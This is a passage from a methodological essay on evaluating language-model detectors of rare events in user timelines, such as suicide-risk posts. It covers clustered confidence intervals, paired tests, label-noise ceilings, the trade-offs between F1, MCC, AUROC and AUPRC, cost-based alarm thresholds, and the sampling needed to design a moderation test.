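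Hwang and colleagues attribute a much smaller difference to overfitting, meaning that the larger model learned accidental details of the roughly 500 training samples. Their detector scored 0.53 when built on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 0.49 with 8 billion. Overfitting could well be the cause, but they used one random seed for all their experiments, and a difference of 0.04 on ten users is weak evidence for it.

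### Posts by the same person

The intervals so far are probably too narrow because they treat every event as an independent trial, when a classifier's errors tend to cluster within a user. Some of this clustering comes from the labels. On TalkLife, a single switch can cover several posts, so missing one switch can count as several misses.

Suppose ten users have two events each, and a detector finds both events for eight users and neither for the other two. Its recall is 16/20, or 80%. Treating the events as independent gives a 95% Wilson interval of 58% to 92%. But each user's second event adds no information, because its outcome always matches the first. The test therefore contains only ten independent results, and the correct interval is wider, from 49% to 94%.

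Usually the outcomes within a user are only partly alike. With *m* events per user and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of two events from the same user, the number of independent events that would carry as much information is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The 2026 test set has about 2.1 switches per user. If ρ were 0.5, the 21 switches would carry about as much information as 13 to 14 independent ones, and the interval for the Llama model's recall would widen from 55%–89% to about 50%–91%. Users with many switches would widen it further.

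Nobody needs to know ρ to take this dependence into account. The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, can draw whole users:

1. Draw ten users at random from the ten test users, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the posts of each drawn user, with their labels and the classifier's answers, and compute the score.
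3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the scores. The rest span the 95% interval.

In the example with two events per user, drawing single events gives an interval of 60% to 95%, and drawing users gives 50% to 100%. The procedure works for any score, including the contest's combination of post-level and timeline-level F1, which has no simple formula for its interval.

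With only ten users, a bootstrap interval still tends to be somewhat too narrow, because the sample may include none of the kinds of people on whom the detector fails. If the score is perfect, the interval has zero width, since every resample is also perfect. The rule of three can still give a bound in that case, if it is applied to users. It shows that a detector that misses no event for any of ten users could still miss at least one event for about a quarter of users in general.

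### Comparing two models on the same posts

Two models may differ in quality even when their intervals overlap. When both classify the same posts, chance features of the sample, such as unusually obscure switches, affect both scores. A paired test removes this shared effect by using only the cases where the models' predictions differ.

McNemar's test does this by counting the events that only one of the two models finds, ignoring those that both find or both miss. Let *b* be the number that only the first model finds, and *c* the number that only the second finds. If the models are equally good, each of these *b* + *c* events is equally likely to favour either model. The *p*-value is the probability, under this assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

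The Llama model found 16 of the 21 switches and XGBoost found 5. These published totals are enough to show that the difference in recall is significant at the 5% level, however much the two sets of switches overlap. If Llama found all five of XGBoost's switches, then Llama alone found 11, XGBoost alone found none, and the *p*-value is 0.001. If the two models found completely different switches, those counts are 16 and 5 and the *p*-value is 0.027.

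The Llama model found 16 switches, and the second system of Ziaei Bideh and colleagues found 8. The *p*-value for the difference depends on how many switches both found. It could be as low as 0.008, if the Llama model found all 8 of the other system's switches (a split of 8 to 0), or as high as 0.096, if they shared only 3 (13 to 5). Readers can't tell which, because the papers give totals and not the prediction for each post.

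If five events favor one classifier and none favor the other, the *p*-value is 0.06. With six, it is 0.03. On 21 switches, therefore, a difference in recall of less than 29 percentage points cannot be significant by this test. The test would almost always miss a real improvement of ten points, which would be useful to moderators.

McNemar's test also assumes independent events. A paired test can avoid this assumption by keeping each user's predictions together. The researcher flips a coin for each user and, on heads, swaps the two models' predictions for that user's whole timeline. After doing this for every user, the researcher recomputes the difference in score. If the models are equally good, the differences after swapping should look like the real one. With ten users there are only 1,024 possible combinations of swaps, so a computer can try them all. The *p*-value is the share of combinations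 that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

### The significance tests for LiFT

Ali and colleagues tested the gains from LiFT, the training method for time-ordered text, more thoroughly than most researchers in this field. For each combination of model, dataset and number of examples, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of test examples and compared the ordinary and LiFT versions on the same samples. They also ran McNemar tests. If LiFT had no effect, 75 comparisons at the 5% level would still produce about four false positives, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. After the correction, 57 of the 72 gains in macro-F1 remained significant.

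The bootstrap resamples single posts rather than users, so it treats posts by the same user as independent. With about 37 posts per timeline on TalkLife, even a correlation of only 0.05 between a user's posts would make the true uncertainty about 1.7 times as large as the bootstrap estimate. A gain that just reached a *p*-value of 0.05 would then have a *p*-value of about 0.24. On Change My View, with about five replies per timeline, the same correlation would increase the uncertainty by only about 10%. LiFT's largest gains would still be clearly significant after this correction, but a smaller gain, such as the smallest OLMo model's increase from 0.290 to 0.321 on TalkLife with three examples, might not be.

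Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. On the rumour data, with no examples in the prompt, the largest Qwen model's gain of 0.02 is significant at the 0.001 level, while the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's gain of 0.26 is not significant even at 0.05. Both models classified the same test posts, but the OLMo comparison may have used far fewer of them, perhaps because many of the model's answers were unusable.

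A separate problem is that Ali and colleagues trained each model once. Their three runs with different random seeds repeat only the testing. A bootstrap over posts or users estimates how the score would change with other test data, but not how retraining the model would change it.

That second kind of variation can be large. Buyanov and colleagues submitted TempoFormer three times in the 2026 contest and scored 0.215, 0.414 and 0.429, while the organisers' version of the same architecture scored 0.572. Buyanov's team report that they could not train it properly before the deadline, so the differences reflect skill and settings as well as random variation.

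Relying on single runs matters most in the experiments where Ali and colleagues removed one part of LiFT at a time. They conclude that the parts work together. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's sharp falls in score on TalkLife probably came mostly from unusable answers, as discussed earlier. If so, the full version may have learned a usable format by chance in its one run. Repeating each run a few times would help decide between these explanations.

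The single runs also weaken the sign tests, which check whether gains occur in one direction more often than expected by chance. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model improved in all 15 combinations of dataset and number of examples, for a *p*-value of 0.00006. But these 15 results come from one trained model, with three from each dataset. If the five training runs are treated as the independent units, all five show an average gain, for a *p*-value of 0.06. LiFT still very likely helps, because the average gain for each model is large, ranging from 0.05 to 0.18.

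The evidence that LiFT helps models make better use of examples is weaker. Ali and colleagues tested this by comparing how much adding examples improved scores in the two versions. The result is a difference between two differences, so it combines the noise of four scores. It was significantly positive in 30 of 75 comparisons, but these tests didn't account for variation across users or repeated training runs.

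### Wrong labels among rare events

All of these methods treat the labels as correct. When events are rare, even a few wrong labels can make a good detector look mediocre. Suppose that 1,000 posts contain 30 real events. The annotators overlook five of them and mark ten ordinary posts as events, so 98.5% of the labels are right. A perfect detector flags the 30 real events and agrees with the annotators on 25. Its measured precision is 25/30, or 0.83, its recall is 25/35, or 0.71, and its F1 is 0.77.

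In general, with *n* real events, of which the annotators miss *u* and to which they add *a* false ones, the highest F1 a perfect detector can get is

$$F_{1,\text{max}} = \frac{2(n-u)}{2n - u + a}$$

If the set were balanced, with 500 real events among the 1,000 posts, the same 15 wrong labels would lower the ceiling only to 0.985.

Annotation errors also lower the measured recall of imperfect detectors. A detector with a true recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 would, on average, flag 20 of the 25 real events that the annotators marked and 0.5 of the 10 false ones. Its measured recall would be 20.5/35, or 0.59. The drop from 0.8 comes entirely from the annotators' mistakes, though a reader would blame the detector.

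The 2026 contest's definition of a switch makes some errors of this kind likely. According to Buyanov and colleagues, a post is a switch if its well-being score differs by more than 2 from the previous post's. In whole points, a post that differs by 2 is ordinary and one that differs by 3 is a switch. Each label depends on two ratings, so an error of one point in either can reverse it.

Suppose each rating is wrong one time in five, by one point up or down at random. A post whose true difference is exactly two or three then gets the wrong label 17% of the time. If ten of 21 real switches were exactly three points, and 20 ordinary posts were exactly two points, the annotators would on average miss between one and two real switches and add between three and four false ones. A perfect detector would then have an F1 of about 0.88 on switches. This shortfall of 0.12 is more than four times the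 gap between first and fourth place in the ranking.

Collecting more posts narrows a confidence interval, but only better labels can raise this ceiling, for example labels from more annotators per post. The ceiling may be low on TalkLife, where a majority of annotators agreed on only 30% of the posts that any of them had marked as a switch. Annotators can check the labels with less work by rereading the posts where the detector and the labels disagree. But if they correct only those labels, the score will be too high, because they will never look at the posts where the detector and the original label are both wrong.

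## Other measures and what each one hides

A team with correct labels and plenty of events still has to choose which measure to report. The table shows the main alternatives to macro-F1 at four post-level event rates, for the classifier from the earlier examples, which has a recall (*r*) of 0.8 and a false-positive rate (*f*) of 0.05. The measures in the last two columns require a numerical score for every post. Their values assume that the scores of events and of ordinary posts follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that one threshold gives both this recall and this false-positive rate.

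| Event rate | Precision | F1, events | Matthews correlation | Balanced accuracy | Area under ROC curve | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.875 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.875 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 14% | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.875 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.875 | 0.96 | 0.18 |

### Scores for yes-or-no labels

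F1 on the event label avoids the main fault of macro-F1, since a classifier that finds nothing scores zero, but it is a poor guide to how readily a team should raise alarms. F1 is twice the number of correct alarms divided by the number of alarms plus the number of events. One more alarm, on a post with probability *p* of being an event, adds 2*p* on average to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.86, an extra alarm helps only if the post is more than 43% likely to be an event, but at an F1 of 0.24 the threshold is 12%. If a team maximises F1, the number of false alarms it will accept to catch one more event therefore depends on the event rate and the quality of the model, although neither changes the harm done by a miss.

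In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) review 32 measures and find that F1 is the only one that fails both of their criteria. The first is that no model should get a better expected score than one that outputs the true probabilities. The second is that a measure should either ignore the harm from errors or weigh it properly. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On data from 894 women, its estimates were too low on average. After they corrected the estimates, F1 got worse, but net benefit, a measure that takes the harm from errors into account, did not.

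Balanced accuracy is the mean of the recalls on the two labels:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{r + (1-f)}{2}$$

Opitz interprets balanced accuracy as the chance of a correct answer when someone picks a label at random and then a random post with that label. Half of the posts picked this way are events, no matter how rare events are in the data. Balanced accuracy therefore stays at 0.875 in every row of the table, even though fewer than two alarms in 100 are correct at an event rate of 0.1%.

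In December 2025, Collot and colleagues recommended balanced accuracy precisely because it ignores the event rate. Their judges only compare how often chatbots misbehave, and nobody acts on a single alarm. Since a judge flags a share *rx* + *f*(1 − *x*) of responses when the true rate of violations is *x*, the difference between two chatbots is

$$\text{measured difference} = (r - f) \times \text{true difference}$$

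The factor *r* − *f*, known as Youden's *J*, is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For the classifier in the table, it is 0.75. Suppose one chatbot breaks the rules in 1% of responses and another in 0.6%. The classifier would flag 5.75% of the first chatbot's responses and 5.45% of the second's. Most of these alarms are false, but the two chatbots receive nearly the same number of false alarms, so the difference in flag rates, 0.3 percentage points, is still three quarters of the true difference of 0.4.

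In 100,000 simulated contests between three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 62% for F1. The simulated chatbots broke the rules in 1% to 50% of responses, and balanced accuracy's advantage may not hold when every rate is near 1%. When two chatbots' violation rates are compared, false alarms cancel on average but still add noise. Of the two safety judges described earlier, Judge A preserves 61% of a true difference between chatbots and Judge B preserves 49%. But if about 1% of responses are violations, A would need roughly 11% more responses than B to detect the same difference, because it raises many more false alarms.

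Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision, and that this matters in some applications. It usually matters for detection in timelines, because a moderator who opens flagged posts or a relative who receives an alert deals with individual alarms.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the alarms:

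$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023) proposes it as the standard measure for yes-or-no classification. But the table shows that MCC falls as the event rate falls. According to *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024), this makes scores harder to compare across datasets.

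When events are rare, MCC is close to the square root of precision times recall, so, like F1, it can give similar scores to classifiers that make opposite errors. At an event rate of 1%, the classifier in the table finds 80% of events with 14% precision, and its MCC is 0.32. A detector that finds only 10% of events but raises no false alarms has an MCC of 0.31. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) attributes part of this to MCC's denominator, which shrinks when a classifier gives nearly every item the same label, raising the score. The paper favors measuring the expected cost of errors directly.

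In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) rescale MCC to run from 0 to 1, so guessing scores 0.5. On that scale, the classifier's MCC of 0.11 in the bottom row of the table becomes 0.55.

### ROC curves against precision-recall curves

A classifier that scores every post raises more or fewer alarms depending on the threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event. The event rate doesn't affect that probability, so AUROC is 0.96 in every row.

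AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the event rate, so the classifier's AUPRC of 0.18 at an event rate of 0.1% is about 180 times better than chance. But the share of alarms that are correct depends on the threshold, and it can be far below 18%. At a recall of 0.8, it is 1.6%. Nearly three quarters of the area comes from thresholds at which the classifier finds less than a quarter of the events.

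Many researchers believe that AUPRC suits imbalanced data better than AUROC. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead readers who misinterpret a low false-positive rate. An AUROC of 0.96 looks excellent, but the plot doesn't show how rare the events are.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the rule that AUPRC is the better measure whenever classes are imbalanced. They found 424 papers that state it, of which 167 cite nothing in support and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim. Their first theorem rewrites both areas as averages over the events. Set the threshold at one event's score *t*, and let *f*(*t*) be the false-positive rate and *q*(*t*) the share of all posts above the threshold. With π for the event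 rate,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \text{mean of } f(t) \qquad\qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi) \times \text{mean of } \frac{f(t)}{q(t)}$$

AUPRC divides by *q*(*t*), so errors among the few highest-scoring posts count for much more.

Suppose that a model ranks 100 posts, and the only two events come 2nd and 50th. Moving either event up by one place corrects one error:

| Ranks of the two events | AUROC | AUPRC |
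|---|---|---|
| 2 and 50 | 0.750 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 50 | 0.755 | 0.52 |
| 2 and 49 | 0.755 | 0.27 |

AUROC rises equally for both corrections, while AUPRC nearly doubles for the first and barely moves for the second. The better measure depends on how the classifier will be used. The first correction helps someone who will read only the top few posts, while the second may be more useful to someone who must not miss an event. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC when misses do serious harm or when nobody yet knows how people will use the model. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests.

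The concern about fairness comes from another of their theorems. If events are much rarer in one group of people than in another, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost always be in the group with more events. In a simulation with event rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly tried small random changes to a model's ranking and kept the change with the best AUPRC. The ranking improved for the 5% group and got worse for the 1% group. When they selected by AUROC instead, it improved for both. On real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar event rates, and it grew with the difference in rates. A team that tuned a detector by AUPRC on a mixture of data from a crisis forum and a general one might therefore improve it mainly for the crisis forum.

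Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. In their simulations, AUROC stayed constant as events became rarer, while AUPRC fell sharply. They also explain that other researchers had seen AUROC rise with imbalance because those studies had added easy non-events. If a team adds nine posts to the test for each ordinary post already there, and all the added posts score below every event, the false-positive rate of the classifier in the table falls from 5% to 0.5% and its AUROC rises from 0.96 to 0.996. Its precision, F1 and AUPRC do not change. Richardson and colleagues regard the higher AUROC as correct, since the task has become easier, but a reader who doesn't know about the added posts would credit the model for the increase.

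Nobody seems to have directly rebutted McDermott and colleagues' theorems. Papers that still favour precision-recall curves mostly base their case on what readers learn from them. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the point that a low false-positive rate can still mean many false alarms. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) found that AUROC agreed less with performance among the top-ranked predictions as imbalance grew, which fits the theorems. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* tested models on a tumour marker present on about 21% of slides. The models had a passable-looking AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 and an AUPRC of 0.41 to 0.45, about twice the chance level, but at the default threshold they found only 7% to 8% of positive slides. AUPRC made the models look weaker than AUROC did, but neither measure reveals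 the low recall, which depends on the threshold as well as the model.

McDermott and colleagues partly concede the point about communication. They object to using AUPRC by default to choose between models, but not to showing the precision-recall curve. Van Calster and colleagues go further, arguing that AUROC is not misleading and that AUPRC has no clear interpretation. But they add that no AUROC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

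One attempt to free the precision-recall curve from the event rate replaces precision with "precision gain", which the software toolbox *meval* (2025) includes:

$$\text{precision gain} = \frac{\text{precision} - \pi}{(1-\pi) \times \text{precision}}$$

Substituting the precision formula into this expression gives 1 − *f*/*r*, so the classifier in the table has a precision gain of 0.94 at every event rate. The measure corrects for the event rate, but it also hides that most of the alarms are false.

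### Recall within a budget of alarms

A moderator has time for a limited number of alarms, so a team can ask how many events the detector finds within that limit. For a budget that covers a fixed number of cases, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, consider precision or recall among the top-ranked cases a suitable measure. Suppose that the moderator reads the 100 highest-scoring posts out of every 10,000:

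| Event rate | Events | Found among the top 100 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 99 | 0.10 | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 47 | 0.47 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 to 6 | 0.56 | 6% |

When the number of alarms is fixed, recall rises as events become rarer, even if the model is no better at detecting them. With a budget of 100 alarms for 10,000 cases and an event rate of 10%, even a perfect detector would have a recall of only 0.10, because 100 alarms cannot cover 1,000 events. Recall within a budget is therefore hard to interpret without the number of events and the highest recall that the budget allows.

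Other researchers limit the false-positive rate. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate of 0.1. That limit is far too high for rare events, because at an event rate of 0.1% it allows about 100 false alarms for every event in the data. The recall of the classifier in the table would drop from 0.8 to 0.19 if the limit were 1 false alarm per 2,500 ordinary posts, the rate calculated earlier for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts.

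*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) instead limits the share of alarms that are false, and rejects AUROC because it does not control that share. If at least half of the alarms must be correct, the classifier's recall is 0.88 at an event rate of 10%, 0.45 at 1% and 0.12 at 0.1%. Each recall figure is easy to act on, but applies only at its stated event rate.

### Getting a score from a model that returns a label

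Both curves and all the budgets need a score for each post, but a prompted language model often returns only a label such as "switch". Its labels give only one point on the ROC curve. Software will still calculate an area from labels coded as 0 and 1, by drawing straight lines from that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot, but the result is balanced accuracy. The classifier in the table would get an "AUROC" of 0.875 from its labels and 0.96 from its scores, so AUROC puts a label-only model at a disadvantage against a model that returns scores. Comparing their recall at the same false-positive rate is fairer.

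With an open-weight model, researchers can read the probability of each possible label directly and divide the event label's probability by the total for all labels. This takes one run per post and gives finely graded scores. It works less well when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning often determines the label, leaving a probability close to 0 or 1.

Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 works with any service, but the scale is coarse. To keep false alarms to 1 in 2,500 ordinary posts, a threshold has to separate the highest-scoring 0.04% of those posts from the rest. No threshold can do that if 1% of ordinary posts share the highest score.

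Researchers can also run the same prompt many times with some randomness and count how often the model reports an event. Twenty runs cost twenty times as much as one and give scores in steps of five percentage points. An event that the model would report in 2% of runs has a 67% chance of never being reported in twenty, which leaves it tied at zero with thousands of ordinary posts. The count also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a model that always mistakes a cheerful greeting for a switch would give it a score of 100%.

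These scores may not be true probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the posts it gives a 10% probability are events. The earlier experiments with content-free text and coin flips give reason to doubt that token probabilities, at least, are calibrated. Neither experiment involved rare events in timelines, so a team has to check calibration on its own labelled posts.

Checking calibration takes a lot of data when events are rare. If a model gives 1,000 posts a probability of about 1%, and ten of them turn out to be events, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. Good calibration is also not enough to detect events. If 1% of posts are events, a model that gives every post a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate events from other posts.

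Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX by logistic recalibration, which fits a simple curve from the model's probabilities to the observed outcomes. A team could do the same with any of the three kinds of score. The correction keeps the posts in the same order, so it changes neither AUROC nor AUPRC.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

Let a false alarm cost *a* and a miss cost *b*. For a post with probability *p* of being an event, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *pb*. The alarm is cheaper when

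$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Using that threshold means accepting up to 19 false alarms for each correct one. The people who bear the consequences have to set this ratio. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40% for performing more extensive surgery, which means accepting from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

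Two measures build these costs into the score. With *N* posts and a threshold of *t*,

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{a \times FP + b \times FN}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Net benefit is the number of correct alarms minus a penalty for false ones. The threshold determines the penalty, and here 19 false alarms cancel out one correct alarm. The table gives both measures as totals for 10,000 posts, 100 of them events, with a false alarm weighted 1 and a miss 19. It uses the same classifier as before, with calibrated scores, and varies only the probability at which the classifier raises an alarm. The net benefit column uses the 19-to-1 ratio throughout.

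| Alarm threshold | Events found | False alarms | Total cost | Net benefit | F1, events | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 1,058 | 1,267 | 33 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 2.7% | 80 | 495 | 875 | 54 | 0.24 | 0.875 |
| 5% | 72 | 280 | 812 | 57 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| 24% | 44 | 43 | 1,107 | 42 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 27 | 10 | 1,397 | 26 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The second row shows the classifier used so far. Balanced accuracy is highest at a threshold of 1%, which is the event rate, F1 at 24%, and accuracy, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad, at 50%. Choosing the threshold by any of these three measures would make the total cost of errors 36% to 72% higher than at the 5% threshold derived from the error costs.

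A detector also has to do better than never raising an alarm or flagging every post. Those two policies would produce losses of 1,900 and 9,900 units, with net benefits of 0 and −421, so every threshold in the table improves on both. At the original threshold, the classifier raises about 6.2 false alarms for each correct one, so it is better than never raising an alarm only if a miss is more than 6.2 times as bad as a false alarm. At an event rate of 0.1%, a miss would have to be more than 62 times as bad, although balanced accuracy is 0.875 at both event rates.

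When people disagree about the costs of errors, a decision curve can show whether the disagreement affects which detector to choose. It plots net benefit over the whole range of thresholds they consider reasonable, and if one detector is ahead throughout, they can choose it without agreeing on the costs. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, does something similar in a single number. Flores and colleagues show that it averages the cost of errors over every possible cost ratio, including ratios nobody considers reasonable, and they propose a version limited to a plausible range. Lower Brier scores are better, and the ordinary version looks deceptively good for rare events. At an event rate of 1%, giving every post a probability of 1% scores 0.0099, even though it doesn't distinguish between posts.

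Expected cost and net benefit both assume that the harms from separate errors add up, which is doubtful for timelines. A second false alarm about the same person on the same day may take little of a moderator's time, since the timeline is already open, but a second alert to that person's family may do more harm than the first. The harm also depends on the action, so one detector may need several thresholds, such as 2% for showing a helpline banner and 40% for alerting a relative.

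## Designing a test that can show reliable detection

Suppose that the moderators of a large support forum want a language model to flag users who may be at risk of suicide. The forum receives a million posts a month, and they expect about one post in 1,000 to be an event. Before running the test, they should write down four choices:

| Choice | Example for this forum |
|---|---|
| Event | A post in which the writer seriously expresses their own current thoughts of suicide |
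| Unit | Annotators label posts, but the main result counts episodes. An episode is a run of events by one user with gaps of less than seven days |
| Allowed delay | An alarm counts if it comes within 24 hours of the episode's first event |
| Alarm budget | 2,000 posts a month, or about 67 a day |

### Why these choices come first

Each choice can change the scores even if the detector stays the same. The definition of an event may matter most. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, built a list of words and phrases to search what teenagers typed on their phones. Staff then read all 8,247 entries that the list flagged in one group of participants. About 53% concerned suicide in some way, but many of those were jokes, exaggerations or remarks about other people. Only about 14.5% of the suicide-related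 entries seriously expressed the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The list's precision is therefore about 53% under the broad definition and roughly 8% under the strict one, and a team that chose its definition after the test could report either figure.

When events come in bursts, recall depends on whether the test counts posts or episodes. If a user writes five event posts in one night and the detector flags only the fourth, recall is 0.2 for posts and 1 for episodes. Episodes are the better unit here, because a moderator who opens the timeline will see all five posts. The time limit keeps an alarm that comes two weeks into an episode from counting as a detection.

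A test should allow only as many alarms as the available staff can review. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. A language model read each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For conversations from September 2025, one positive reading was enough to send a conversation to clinicians if Ash's own safety classifier had missed it. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so the team required three positive readings out of four for December. Recall measured at the September setting would not have applied to the December one. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a systematic review, found no study that had examined alert burden, and it suggests reporting performance at a constant alert rate, such as flagging one patient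 in 20.

The team should also set a pass mark. For example, it could require that the lower end of the 95% interval for episode recall be above 0.6 while the detector stays within its budget.

### Keeping users and dates apart

The team needs separate sets of labelled posts for prompt examples, for tuning the prompt and alarm threshold, and for the final test. Each user should appear in only one set. One person's posts resemble each other, so a model that has been given a labelled post by a user may match its phrases or circumstances to that user's other posts, an advantage it would not have with new users. The model can still use test users' earlier posts as context, without labels.

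In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (2023), Swaminathan, López and colleagues describe a detector of crisis messages at Cerebral, an American online mental-health provider. They first split 1,202 labelled messages at random into a training set and a test set. Many of these messages came from the week before a patient reported a crisis, so one patient's messages from that week could end up in both sets. Their second test mostly avoided this problem by using every message that patients sent in October 2022, six months after the training period.

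Testing on later posts also matters because a service's users change. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot in 2024. Within six months, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of conversations. New users accounted for most of the shift, while individual users hardly changed their habits. If a detector were tuned and tested on posts from April, the test would not include people who join in summer. On the forum, the prompt examples and tuning data could come from January to April and the test data from June.

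Hicke and Tomlinson also found that frequent users differed from occasional ones much more than either group changed over time. Frequent users write most of the posts in a random sample, so the team should report results separately for each activity level.

The test set can be used for only one final test. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the results, those posts have become tuning data, and the next version must be tested on new posts. Otherwise the score will tend to be too high, as Ziaei Bideh and colleagues' validation score probably was.

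### How many events the test needs

If the team expects a recall of *r* and wants a 95% interval of about *d* on either side, the number of events it needs is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

For a recall of 0.8 and a margin of 10 percentage points, the test needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 61 events. If annotators label posts at random, the number of posts they would have to read to find 61 events is 61 divided by the event rate.

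| Margin | Events | Random posts at a 1% event rate | Random posts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 61 | 6,100 | 61,000 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 24,600 | 246,000 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 68,300 | 683,000 |

One annotator would need about 340 hours to label 61,000 posts at 20 seconds each, and reliable labels require more than one annotator. The calculation also assumes that events are independent. If each user had two events whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the team would need about 92 events for the same margin of error.

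A margin of 10 points is lenient by medical standards. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, suggest an interval with a total width of at most 0.1, which corresponds to the second row. An older guideline is to include at least 100 events. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* calculates that this takes about 1,760 patients when 5.7% have the outcome. At a rate of 0.1%, it would take 100,000 posts. Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise against such rules of thumb and recommend calculating the sample size for each model and setting.

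Precision takes much less labeling to estimate, because the team only has to label alarms. If precision is near 0.3, labeling 323 alarms is enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and the forum's detector raises 2,000 a month.

### Labelling the alarms and a sample of the rest

The team can therefore have annotators label every post that the detector flagged and a random sample of the posts it did not flag. The team should mix the two groups together and not tell annotators which posts were flagged, because knowing this could influence how they label a doubtful post.

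Suppose the detector flags 2,000 of the month's 1,000,000 posts, 600 of them correctly. Annotators also label 5,000 of the other 998,000 posts and find one event.

| Part | Posts | Labelled | Events found | Posts that each label represents | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 998,000 | 5,000 | 1 | about 200 | 200 |

The estimated recall is 600/800, or 0.75, but it depends on a single missed event found in a sample of 5,000 unflagged posts. Scaled up to all unflagged posts, the exact 95% interval runs from about 5 missed events to about 1,100, so recall could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.99. Precision is 30%, with an interval of only 28% to 32%.

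Even if the sample had contained no events, the detector could still have missed about 600 by the rule of three, which would put recall at 0.5.

To estimate this recall to within 10 points, the annotators would need to find 13 or 14 missed events, which would take about 67,000 labels among the unflagged posts. Sampling at random from the whole forum would take about 90,000 labels. Two-part sampling therefore saves much of the labelling needed to estimate precision, but only about a quarter of the labelling needed to estimate recall.

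To measure episode-level recall, the team should sample whole weeks of users' timelines instead of single posts. The detector may miss one post in an episode but flag another, and annotators can only see this if they read the surrounding timeline.

#### Sampling by score

If the detector gives every post a score, most of the events it misses should lie just below the alarm threshold. The annotators can find more of them by concentrating on that region. Suppose they divide the same 5,000 labels between the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged posts and all the others:

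| Part | Posts | Labelled | Events found | Posts that each label represents | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 18 | 10 | 180 |
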